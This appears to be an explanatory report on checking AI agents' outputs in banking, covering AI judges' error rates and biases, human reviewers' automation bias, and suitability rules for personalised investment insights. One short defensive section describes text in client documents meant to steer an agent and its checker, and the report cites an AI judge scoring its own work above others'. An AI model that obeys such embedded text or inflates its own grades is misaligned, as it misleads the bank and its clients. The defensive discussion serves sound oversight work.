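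Changing the type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one specialised decision model. Ordinary code is a more promising second check because it does not interpret text, provided that its inputs do not come from the model that wrote the report.

### What sways an AI judge

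An AI judge is inexpensive to run and can assess things that no formula covers, such as whether a client's explanation is coherent, but it can miss bad content that is well written.

Krumdick and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the spreadsheets that people had graded. Its scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the human scores when it used only a short scoring guide, and 0.62 when it used the detailed rubric. Even with the rubric, it rated the agents' work too highly. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% over all 25 tasks, while the human graders gave 70.9% on the ten they graded. Sonnet also scored its own spreadsheets slightly above those of Claude Opus 4.6, and Krumdick and colleagues found significant bias in its self-assessment.

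Stronger LLM judges are harder to fool, but they can still be biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with harmless extra text. On its measure, length bias was 0.55 for a very small model and about 0.13 for the strongest ones tested.

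False references are a particular danger in source-of-wealth reports. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes earlier research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI and human judges. The S$12 million report could sway a judge without a fake reference, because it can cite a genuine agreement.

AI judges can also accept too much. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges assessed feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In *FinVerBench*, by contrast, most models objected to nearly everything. The models and tasks differ, so it is hard to isolate the cause, but a bank can't assume that an AI judge's mistakes will mostly be false alarms.

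Asking the judge narrower questions should help. The bank can ask what percentage the client owned on the date of sale and where the document states it, rather than whether the report is accurate. Ordinary code can then do the multiplication. The judge isn't given the report's prose, so the quality of the writing can't affect the answer.

### Old rules and old records

A check can work as designed and still confirm a wrong figure because its data is out of date. Suppose the client sold some shares to a partner a year before the company sale, so the client owned only 25% at the time of the sale and received S$3 million from it. If the register in the file predates the transfer to the partner, the verifier calculates S$4.8 million and passes a report that gives this amount.

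An outdated rule can also stop a correct report. Suppose the bank changes its template so that the price field holds the price of the client's stake, S$4.8 million, but nobody updates the gate. The gate multiplies by 40% again, gets S$1.92 million and escalates the correct report. Staff who see this every day will soon stop taking the alert seriously.

A bank can require a date on every document and compare it with the date of the event. It can also give each rule an owner and a review date. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (July 2026), Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues recommend retesting the system on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios after any change of model, instructions, search index or tool. They work for Prometeia, a company with experience of validating AI systems in financial institutions. Their paper argues for a method and contains no measurements.

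### Text meant to steer the agent or the checker

If the agent and the checker both read a client's whole document, text in it that is meant to influence software can affect both. Using a second model as the checker then adds little protection.

The main defense is to treat everything in a client's document as information to examine, never as an instruction. One component can extract a few expected values, such as a price, a date and a percentage, and pass only those to the checker. That component should be unable to approve or file anything. Then, if the text misleads it, the damage is limited to a wrong value, which other evidence may contradict.

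Payzun and colleagues also recommend cleaning retrieved material, validating outputs, limiting permissions, keeping logs and having people approve high-impact steps. They advise firms to test whether these controls work under realistic attack. If a scan finds text that looks like an instruction, the bank should hold the file and have a person examine it, because an honest client rarely has a reason to include such text.

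### What happens to 1,000 assessments

In a hypothetical example, an agent writes 1,000 assessments and 80 of them are wrong. An automated check catches 75% of the wrong ones and falsely flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Correct | 46 | 874 | 920 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

The check cuts the share of wrong assessments from 8% of those the agent writes to 2.2% of those the bank releases (20 of 894). People need to look at only 106 assessments instead of 1,000, but the 20 wrong assessments that pass the check take effect without anyone having read them.

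If the agent improves, a smaller share of the flags will be right. If only 8 in 1,000 assessments were wrong, the same check would catch 6 of them and flag about 50 correct ones. Roughly one flag in nine would then point to a real error, compared with more than half in the first case.

A second check with the same 75% catch rate would reduce the 20 false passes to 5 if the two checks missed errors independently. If their misses had a correlation of 0.56, as the errors of the three leading judges did, about 13 false passes would remain. The second check would also raise false alarms. If these were independent of the first check's, the total would rise from 46 to about 90.

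Putting published rates into the same calculation shows how widely checks vary.

| Check | Wrong assessments released, of 80 | Correct assessments flagged, of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20 | 46 |
| FinVerify, on multi-step questions | 9 | 540 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, on rounded accounts (Panda) | 17 | 0, but possibly up to about 75 |
| GPT-5.5, on unrounded accounts (Panda) | 0 | 920 |
| AI judges of programming feedback (*Beyond Consensus*) | More than 60 | Fewer than 37 |

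The checks cannot be ranked from the table, because each was tested on different material. Claude Sonnet 4's seemingly excellent result comes from neatly formatted accounts with at most one planted error each. A client's file of scanned agreements and payslips would be a harder test.

### How a firm can measure its own check

Since published rates vary so much, a firm needs to measure the rates on its own documents. Staff can start by copying old reports that they have verified thoroughly and putting one known error in each copy. One copy might give the price of the whole company as the client's proceeds, while another might lack its share register. The firm then runs the check on a mix of altered and unaltered copies and counts the false passes and false alarms. If a document that the check needs is missing, abstaining should count as the right answer.

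If a check catches 60 of 80 planted errors, its measured detection rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 83%. The planted errors also need to resemble those the agent makes. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write many of the 4,123 errors in its 973 mostly Chinese financial documents, and five experts checked them. GPT-4o also scored highest at finding the errors. It may have been the best of the models tested, all of which are now old, or it may have had an advantage in finding errors it wrote itself. A bank that uses one model to plant errors should also test the check with errors from other sources.

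In **shadow running**, the check runs on live files alongside the bank's normal process, but its verdicts have no effect. The bank later compares them with what staff decided. This tests the check on real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. However, an error missed by both the check and the staff counts as a success, so the bank should have a random sample of passed reports investigated from scratch. At the rates in the example, about seven of 300 passed reports would be wrong.

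Repeated trials show whether a check misses the same errors every time, which an average catch rate does not. A check that catches 75% of errors may catch each error on three runs out of four, or it may catch the same three-quarters on every run and always miss the rest. Running the check twice and stopping the report if either run flags it would cut the misses to about 6% in the first case but would not reduce them in the second. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, uses repeated attempts but warns that a repeatable grade is not necessarily a correct one. It also looks for cases in which the total balance is right but the money went to someone not entitled to it, which is similar to the error in the S$12 million report.

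When a check fails, the bank needs to find the cause. Payzun and colleagues suggest replaying the same task with one part changed, for example a different model or a fixed set of documents. If the check misses the S$12 million error when it has to find the share register itself but catches it when given the register, the fault is in the search. They also advise reporting results by category and including the worst failures. An overall catch rate of 75% could mean 95% on salaries and 20% on company sales, which usually involve far more money.

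Once a firm knows both rates, it can estimate how often its agent is wrong without investigating every report. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate a judge's two rates from examples that people have labelled and then correct for its mistakes. In the example, the check passes 89.4% of assessments, so a manager might assume that 10.6% are wrong. The correction is:

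share correct = (share passed + catch rate − 1) ÷ (catch rate + share of correct assessments passed − 1)

This gives (0.894 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.92, so 8% of the assessments are wrong, which matches the 80 in 1,000. The correction estimates how many assessments are wrong but can't identify which of the released ones are wrong.

### A result that would settle the question

A convincing trial would use client files from several banks, none of which the check's developers had seen. It would include errors made by current agents as well as planted ones. Investigators with access to outside records would establish the truth about every file, including those the check passed. The banks' existing reviewers would work on the same files separately, so the trial could compare the errors each process let through. The studies described here mostly use public company filings, and none makes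 this comparison.

The case for automatic release would be strong if the check let through no more serious errors than the existing review and flagged no more correct reports than staff could handle. The check would have to meet this standard separately for company sales, inheritances, incomplete files and false documents. If it did well on average but missed errors in the largest or most complicated cases, those who want a person to approve such reports would be right, though a bank could still release the salary reports automatically.

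The trial would have to be large. If investigators found no serious error in 300 released reports, the bank could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 reports without a serious error. OCBC had fully onboarded only about 50 clients through HELIOS by the time of its announcement, and even a perfect record on 50 reports would be consistent with an error rate of almost 6%. An advisory firm whose agent drafts 600 insights in a morning could collect enough cases in a day and then spend weeks investigating them. For source-of-wealth reports, several banks would probably have to pool their results.

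## Do human reviewers catch the errors that reach them?

In the example of 1,000 assessments, the automated check flags 106 and sends them to a reviewer. Of these, 60 are wrong. If the reviewer approves all 106, the bank has delayed them without stopping any errors, so the value of the approval step depends on how many of the 60 the reviewer catches.

Reviewers may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The idea comes from aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable.

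In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals, reported in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework. In another survey, covered in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% said AI errors had reached the board or outside audiences. Neither survey measures how many errors reviewers catch.

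### Experiments on people who review AI output

The experiment closest to a bank's document review used crowdworkers rather than bankers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to accept or reject the figure. The researchers had written the figures, so they knew which were wrong. They scored responses to the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

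Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures that were in the table but belonged to another year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions printed on the screen. They were also sometimes too strict. Only 21% accepted a correct figure from one table, because the table showed the same emissions measured in two ways.

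The S$12 million error partly resembles both of the last two kinds. The figure is genuine, but the correct one is not printed anywhere, so the reviewer must know how to calculate it. An inexperienced reviewer's detection rate might therefore be closer to 31% than 77%.

Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was so small. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

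In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The teachers could see which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark. Half were told that a colleague had given the mark and half that an AI had.

When the student deserved 8 and the original mark of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 if it came from an AI. After statistical adjustment, the AI label increased this error by 22%. When the student deserved 2, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers therefore deferred too much to the original mark, whoever had given it. If bankers behave similarly, they may be slow to question an agent's unjustified warning about a client.

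Explanations and pay did not stop finance professionals from following discriminatory AI advice in one experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, about half from banking and half from human resources. The bankers chose between pairs of loan applicants and earned more if their chosen applicant repaid more. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, others from an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, even though both showed how much each characteristic had influenced the advice and participants knew that the second could lead them to discriminate.

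This evidence concerns biased advice, not factual errors, and the participants had no document that would have shown them the right answer. But it suggests that a bank can't rely on explaining how an agent reached its conclusion. The reviewer of the S$12 million report needs a different kind of explanation, one that includes what the share register shows.

There is less direct evidence on time pressure. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people relied more on an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide.

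### Whether experience helps

Crowdworkers want to finish quickly and have little stake in the result, so their performance may be a poor guide to how compliance officers perform. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence had experts doing tasks from their own work. The evidence was much weaker in studies where such experts did show the bias.

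Experts may do better because they know things the AI doesn't. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Much of the benefit probably came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. Similarly, a relationship manager who knows that the client had two partners can catch the S$12 million error, but an internal reviewer who has never met the client can't unless the documents make it obvious.

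Experienced people can also reject good work. In experiments described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), highly experienced auditors ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. According to the Gies College of Business (2026), auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good AI-based advice. A bank with such reviewers could have few false passes and still lose most of its agent's benefit, because staff would redo correct reports.

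Most studies of anti-money-laundering work have not measured whether reviewers catch errors. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six experienced investigators rated AI-written drafts of suspicious-activity reports, which firms file with the authorities. They gave the drafts 70% for completeness and estimated a time saving of 61%. These ratings don't show whether the investigators would have noticed a false statement in a draft.

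### Machine speed and partial records

Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026) argue in a working paper, *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, that human review will become less reliable as banks use more agents, however good the reviewers are. They give three reasons. Agents work much faster than people. Reviewers usually see a summary or the final output, not the searches and tool calls behind it. And if reviewers did see every step, there would be too much for them to check reliably.

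One proposal is to keep human review but trigger it only when particular events occur, such as a failed check or an unusual sequence of actions. People would spend more of their time designing workflows, setting thresholds and examining monitoring data.

Selective review largely solves the problem of speed. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. When three analysts used it in live work for a month, 89% of alerts proved worthwhile, up from 61% under the old rules, so the analysts wasted less time on false alarms. But this figure covers only the accounts the system flagged. The system also wrote an explanation of each alert, which may have made the analysts more willing to agree with it.

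Whether a reviewer can catch an error from a partial record depends on the error. A short approval screen is enough to catch the S$12 million error. But an agent researching a prospective client might find a newspaper article about someone else with the same name and summarize it accurately. The reviewer would see the mistake only by asking how the agent had matched the article to the client, so the reviewer needs the evidence for the match as well as the article.

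Even then, experts can mistake a fabricated source for an authentic one. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a study in which ten expert reviewers accepted fabricated reports about cyber threats as often as authentic ones. The sample is small and the field is different, but HELIOS also gathers information from public sources. The same review describes human oversight as the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in investigations.

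### From 106 flagged assessments to 32 errors

If the reviewer recognises 80% of the 60 wrong assessments in the flagged group, they stop 48 and pass 12. The automated check had already released another 20 wrong assessments without human review, so 32 take effect.

wrong assessments that take effect = wrong assessments written × (1 − check's catch rate × reviewer's catch rate)

= 80 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.80) = 32

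Even a perfect reviewer would leave uncorrected the 20 errors that the check released. Based on the rates in Beck and colleagues' experiment, a weak reviewer could leave many more. Those rates are an unusually good fit here because 57% of the experiment's scored figures were wrong, the same proportion as in the flagged group.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Wrong assessments the reviewer passes | Wrong assessments nobody sees | Total that take effect |
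|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 80% (the example) | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| 77% (figure from the wrong year or category) | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| 31% (error against a definition) | 41 | 20 | 61 |

In the last row, the check and the reviewer together stop only 19 of the 80 errors. The bank would have a record of a person approving 41 of the wrong assessments, which might be worse than having no reviewer.

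The flagged group also includes 46 correct assessments. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, about five clients face delays or needless questions.

### More flags can let more errors through

Making the automated check more sensitive might reduce the 20 unseen errors, but only if reviewers have time to examine the extra flags.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent:

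chance of finding an error = 1 − e^(−minutes spent ÷ average minutes needed to find it)

If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a reviewer who spends eight minutes on a case has about an 80% chance of finding it. Reviewing the 106 flagged assessments at that pace takes about 14 hours.

Suppose a more sensitive check catches 72 of the 80 wrong assessments but also flags 140 correct ones. The reviewer then has 212 cases to review in the same 14 hours, or about four minutes per case.

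| What the reviewer reads | Minutes per case | Reviewer's catch rate | Wrong assessments that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 flagged by the original check | 8 | 80% | 32 |
| 212 flagged by the more sensitive check | 4 | 55% | 40 |
| All 1,000, with no automated check | 0.85 | 16% | 68 |

The more sensitive check finds 12 more errors, but the hurried reviewer then lets so many errors through that the final result is worse. The last row shows why requiring a person to approve everything can also make the result worse if the bank does not hire more reviewers.

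The largest share of outputs that a bank can flag is therefore:

reviewer minutes available ÷ (minutes per case × number of outputs)

A reviewer who spends eight minutes on each insight can review about 22 in three hours. If an adviser's firm has 600 insights and only that reviewer, a check can flag less than 4% of them for review. If a check performed as FinVerify did on multi-step questions, it would flag 611 of 1,000 assessments, and reviewing those at eight minutes each would take more than 80 hours.

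The formula is a simplification, and a bank would need to time its own reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that experienced caseworkers for food assistance in one US state took less than five minutes to check a household's income and about seven and a half minutes for a broader check. More time does not always help, and it is of little use to a reviewer who does not know the rule. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, although participants who took longer did catch more errors after adjustment for age, attitudes and other factors.

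A better agent may not reduce the number of errors that get through. In the theoretical model of *Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process* (2026), an AI tool leads the auditor to put in less effort, so the chance of detecting actual fraud stays the same. Lijo reaches a similar result for people who check AI drafts. As the drafts improve, a well-informed reviewer spends less time on each, and errors get through at the same rate until the drafts are good enough to leave unchecked. Both results are predictions, but they give banks a reason to measure errors as well as hours saved.

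### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing the source beside each figure is sensible but not enough. Beck and colleagues' participants had the table in front of them and still missed nearly a quarter of the figures taken from the wrong place in it. The teachers stayed too close to the suggested mark even with a list of correct answers. Neither experiment included a group without the source, so neither measured how much it helped. Showing the source probably helps mainly by making errors faster to find. In Lijo's formula, if reviewers spend four minutes per case, cutting the average search time from five minutes to two and a half would raise the catch rate from 55% to 80%.

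The screen should also make rejecting a figure as easy as accepting it. When Beck and colleagues required participants to type the correct value after rejecting a figure, participants rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. Overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct ones. But a bank that is more concerned about missed errors than false alarms should let reviewers flag a figure with one click and leave the correction for later.

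The approval screen could require reviewers to enter their own figure for the largest sources of wealth before they see the agent's. Agreeing with the agent would then take as much effort as disagreeing, and the agent's figure couldn't influence theirs. The teachers' results suggest that this influence is strong, but Goulas and colleagues did not test hiding the mark. Recchia and colleagues tested a related idea with 192 people and an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This improved accuracy when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

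In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Telling reviewers to do more research could therefore make them more confident in wrong answers if they look mainly for confirmation.

Planting known errors among the reports is a good way to measure how well reviewers catch errors, but there is little evidence that it makes them more alert. Consultant Leigh Coney recommends it in American Banker, along with sharing the results anonymously with the team. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who began with three wrong figures did no better on the next seven than those who began with three correct ones. However, nobody told them that they had seen errors, and a bank could give its reviewers that feedback. The bank would need many planted errors to judge one person. If a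 reviewer catches 16 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If the reviewer misses a planted error, the bank must also withdraw it before it takes effect.

Warning reviewers that the AI can make errors might also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the participants who received a warning reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. Those who noticed errors may still have missed some. The warning should also give a realistic error rate. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the real rate, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it was given the real rate. People may react differently, but if a bank advertises its agent as 99% accurate, its staff may stop checking.

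Of these remedies, only reading some of the unflagged assessments can catch any of the 20 errors nobody sees. If the reviewer reads a random 100 of the 894 released assessments, about two will be wrong. This takes another 13 hours, at eight minutes each, and prevents fewer than two errors on average. To prevent errors, the bank should instead choose the cases with the most at stake, such as the largest company sales.

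Chohlas-Wood's simulation supports having reviewers search cases that AI hasn't flagged as well as those it has. It compares ways of finding mistakes in US food assistance before payments go out, assuming that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of those. With AI flags alone, 19 of 27 states and districts brought their error rate below a legal threshold. When reviewers also searched unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest, 26 did. The gain came partly from catching errors that leave no trace in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. An undisclosed partner in a client's company is a similar problem for financial assessments.

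Lijo's model can also help decide whether to read all the released assessments. If a search takes five minutes on average and repairing an error takes ten, leaving them unread makes sense only when the harm from each escaped error is equivalent to less than about four hours of work. That may be true of a market note for an adviser, but it is very unlikely for a source-of-wealth report that the bank uses to accept a client.

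A second reviewer helps less if they miss the same errors as the first, as with a second automated check. Of the 12 errors that the first reviewer misses, the second would also miss two or three if their misses were independent, but about seven if the misses had a correlation of 0.5. Beck and colleagues note that when people correct machine-made labels, their agreement can make the labels look more accurate than they are. The second reviewer should therefore start from the documents, without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

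### A trial with bank reviewers

To find out whether human reviewers catch errors, researchers would need relationship managers and compliance staff from several banks to review the kind of files they normally handle. The trial should last months. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that people who check something every day and find nothing wrong will "tune out". Beck and colleagues' participants spent about nine minutes on their ten tables, too short a time for boredom to set in.

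The researchers would randomly assign files to different forms of review. One group of reviewers would get only the client's documents and write down the main figures. A second group would also get the agent's draft. If the second group missed more of the errors in the draft than the first group made on its own, showing reviewers the draft would be doing harm. A third group would get the draft with the relevant passages beside each figure, and a fourth would have to enter its own figure before seeing the agent's. The researchers could also test AI assistance for reviewers. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers had an hour to find errors in an AI-written paper, some with audit agents and others without AI tools.

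For each file, the researchers would record the minutes the reviewer spent, the errors they caught and the correct statements they wrongly changed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends also recording the type of review, how much AI helped with it and when each defect was found. This would separate errors that the reviewer caught from those found only after the report had taken effect.

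To distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%, researchers would need about 80 wrong reports in each group, and more if each reviewer handled many of them. A flagged queue like the one in the example would contain that many in 140 reports, but it would take 4,000 unflagged reports with an error rate of 2%. The researchers could plant errors to reduce the number of reports needed, but too many would make the work more interesting than the real job.

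If ordinary reviewers approved most of the serious errors but reviewers who entered their own figures caught them, banks should keep the reviewer and redesign the approval screen. If every group missed the same errors, adding reviewers would not help much, and banks should spend the money on better documents and automated checks.

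## When does a personalised insight need a suitability check?

An insight can be accurate and still be bad for the client. For example, an agent might correctly report a retired client's balance and describe a fund, then suggest that she put money she needs next year into that fund. Suitability rules generally require a firm to consider whether a recommendation fits the client's needs, means and tolerance for risk. People disagree about whether a firm should apply the same test to an insight that only the adviser sees.

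### Internal note or first draft of the advice

One side argues that an insight drafted for an adviser is internal material and doesn't need its own suitability check. Legal duties mostly apply to what the firm recommends to the client, and an adviser can discard a bad suggestion. Advisers also read analysts' notes and product updates, which nobody tests against each client's finances. The adviser must assess suitability before recommending anything, so checking the draft would duplicate that work, and the earlier check would miss whatever the adviser knows but never recorded. Reviewers would also spend time on suggestions that most clients never hear.

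The other side replies that the insight shapes the advice before the adviser decides anything, because it influences which client the adviser calls and which product they discuss. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment stayed too close to a suggested mark even though they could see the correct answers. Nobody has shown that investment advisers do the same, but it would be surprising if they didn't. The adviser's own assessment may also rely on the same client record that misled the agent.

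The first side is mostly right about the law, and the second is probably right about how people work. A reminder that a client's bond matures on Friday needs no suitability check. A draft proposing that the client put the proceeds into the bank's new fund is a recommendation that hasn't been sent yet. If the adviser can forward it with one click, the bank should check it as if the client will read it.

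### Where information becomes a recommendation

In the UK, a firm makes a personal recommendation when it suggests that someone buy, sell or hold a particular investment, and either presents the suggestion as suitable for that person or bases it on their circumstances. A firm that does this must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives, including how much loss the client can bear and how much risk they want to take.

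An agent that reads a client's accounts can easily produce an insight that needs a suitability check. According to The Paypers, the FCA acknowledges that the question is complex when language models rely on personalised context. Meta avoided the problem when it launched its Muse agent in the UK. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that the British version, unlike the American one, cannot use people's bank balances, investments or mortgages to give personalised guidance.

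US regulators decide from the facts of each case whether a message is a recommendation. They consider whether a customer could reasonably see it as a call to action, and whether it would influence them to trade. The more closely a firm tailors a message to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. When a broker makes a recommendation to a retail customer, Regulation Best Interest requires the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing it is in the customer's best interest, and not to put the broker's own interests first. FINRA's older suitability rule covers recommendations outside that regulation. Investment advisers, who usually charge for continuing advice, owe their clients a broader fiduciary duty.

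Singapore's Financial Advisers Act requires an adviser to have a reasonable basis for a recommendation, given the client's objectives, financial situation and particular needs. However, Singapore exempts firms from this duty for many recommendations to accredited investors, who meet a wealth or income test and agree to the status. The client in the invented case would probably qualify with either S$4.8 million or S$12 million. A private bank there may have to decide for itself whether to check suitability for the clients who receive the most personalised insights.

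The table applies these tests to a client with S$900,000 in cash. The classifications are approximate, since each regulator would consider the whole context.

| Insight | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "You have S$900,000 in cash" | Information |
| "Inflation reduces what cash can buy" | General information |
| "Our bond fund yields 4%", sent to every client | Usually advertising |
| "Our bond fund yields 4%", sent because the agent noticed this client's cash | Uncertain, and closer to a recommendation |
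| "You retire in ten years, so consider moving S$300,000 into our bond fund" | Recommendation |

The sentence about the 4% yield is the same in both rows, and only the agent's reason for sending it differs. Software that reads only the text cannot detect this difference, so the gate also needs a record of why the agent chose this client. A disclaimer that the message is not advice helps little, because regulators consider what the message does.

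### Targeted support in the UK

Since 6 April 2026, the UK has had a category between general guidance and full advice, called targeted support. Under the rules in the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025), a firm designs suggestions for groups of consumers with common characteristics. The FCA estimates that existing advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people. Professional Adviser's *Barclays receives targeted support authorisation* (2026) reported in September that the bank planned a "carefully controlled rollout". LBC's *Customers ‘to get more support to make informed decisions about their money’* reported that 19 firms had permission by December.

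The firm assesses suitability for the group when it designs the suggestion, not for each person who receives it. Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025) adds that the firm must have reasonable grounds to expect the support to leave clients better off than no support would. JD Supra's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support For Pensions* explains that the rules also limit how detailed a group's definition can be and require firms to label the service, to keep targeted support separate from full advice.

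An agent could deliver targeted support by matching clients to groups and sending each group's suggestion unchanged. The pre-execution check would confirm that the client belongs to the group and that the agent has not changed the text. If the agent added a sentence about the client's upcoming divorce, it would be personalising the suggestion in a way nobody had assessed. A wrong fact could also put the client in the wrong group, where even a well-designed suggestion may do harm.

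On 2 December 2026 the FCA published final rules to make another service, limited scope advice, easier to offer. Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms* explains that this service is a suitable recommendation based on a narrow set of one client's circumstances. It is not a new regulated activity. The rules take effect on 2 June 2027.

| | Targeted support | Limited scope advice | Holistic advice |
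|---|---|---|---|
| Whose circumstances count | A defined group's | One client's, as far as relevant | One client's, comprehensively |
| Where the firm assesses suitability | Group | Individual | Individual |
| Position in December 2026 | Available from authorised firms | Simpler rules due in June 2027 | Available |

A personalised insight about where to invest one lump sum looks most like limited scope advice. The firm will have to decide which facts are relevant, though it will not have to review all of the client's finances. This decision is hard to leave to an agent, which can treat a fact as irrelevant only because it never looked for it.

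General-purpose chatbots may give similar suggestions without being regulated. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that in July the FCA-commissioned Mills Review recommended a short study of such models within three to six months. The study may change what is regulated, but a bank's own insight agent is not exempt in the meantime.

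### The facts behind a suitability check

The three countries' rules differ in detail, but a useful check needs much the same facts in each.

| Fact | What it can change | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Whether the client needs growth, income or safety | After a marriage, divorce, illness or new plan |
| Horizon | Whether the client can wait for prices to recover | Continuously, as the date approaches |
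| Means | How much the client can invest and afford to lose | With each large payment or change in income |
| Risk tolerance | How large a fall the client will accept | Unpredictably |
| Existing holdings | Whether a purchase adds too much of one thing | With each trade and price change |

Each entry in a record needs its own date, because a record marked "updated yesterday" may contain yesterday's new address and a risk answer from 2022. Under the UK's existing rules, firms that provide ongoing advice on most investments must reassess suitability at least once a year (Lister, *FCA Changes To Ongoing Advice Rules*, 2026). The new rules replace this annual requirement with periodic reviews, according to COVER's *FCA limited scope advice to launch in 2027* (2026). An agent that writes every week will therefore often use facts that nobody has reviewed for months.

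People often change their answers to questions about risk. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey in which 3,712 people answered the same question in 2007 and 2009. They chose from four levels of risk, and 41% chose a different level the second time. The 2008 financial crisis explains some of this, but in a separate study with no crisis in between, a third of participants changed their answer by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10 within six months.

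Bakshi and colleagues then asked seven models for advice on 800 of the surveyed households, changing only the risk answer. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 points on average for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by up to 35 for other models. Repeating a request without changes moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some of the movement may be justified, since a client who has become more cautious should get different advice, but much of it probably reflects the client's mood when filling in the form.

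Telling the models that risk answers are unreliable had the side effect of raising the stock allocation from 4% to 22% for clients unwilling to take any risk. Asking the client one clarifying question worked much better in a scripted test. When the client corrected a mistaken answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded to changes the client confirmed. Real clients may not answer so clearly, but a bank can easily ask one question before acting on a risk answer that differs from the last one.

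### When models ignore the client's other facts

Checking that all the client's facts are present doesn't show that the agent used them. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products. They then fitted simpler statistical models to find which facts predicted the recommendations. For most of the GPT models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, while income counted for very little. For GPT-5.4, the weight was spread more evenly. Fieberg and colleagues (2025) found a similar reliance on risk tolerance.

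A client who will need the money next year shouldn't get much the same advice as one who can wait 20 years. Ross and Lo can identify this fault without claiming to know the right portfolio for any client. A reviewer can't detect it by reading one insight, because the agent may mention the client's horizon in a fluent explanation but ignore it when choosing what to suggest. A bank could test for the fault by changing one fact, such as the horizon, and running the agent again. If the suggestion stays the same, a person should find out why.

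Letting the models search the web made their portfolios more diversified, but also made the GPT-5.4 family's portfolios more alike across clients. Current market information can therefore improve a recommendation in one way while making it less personal.

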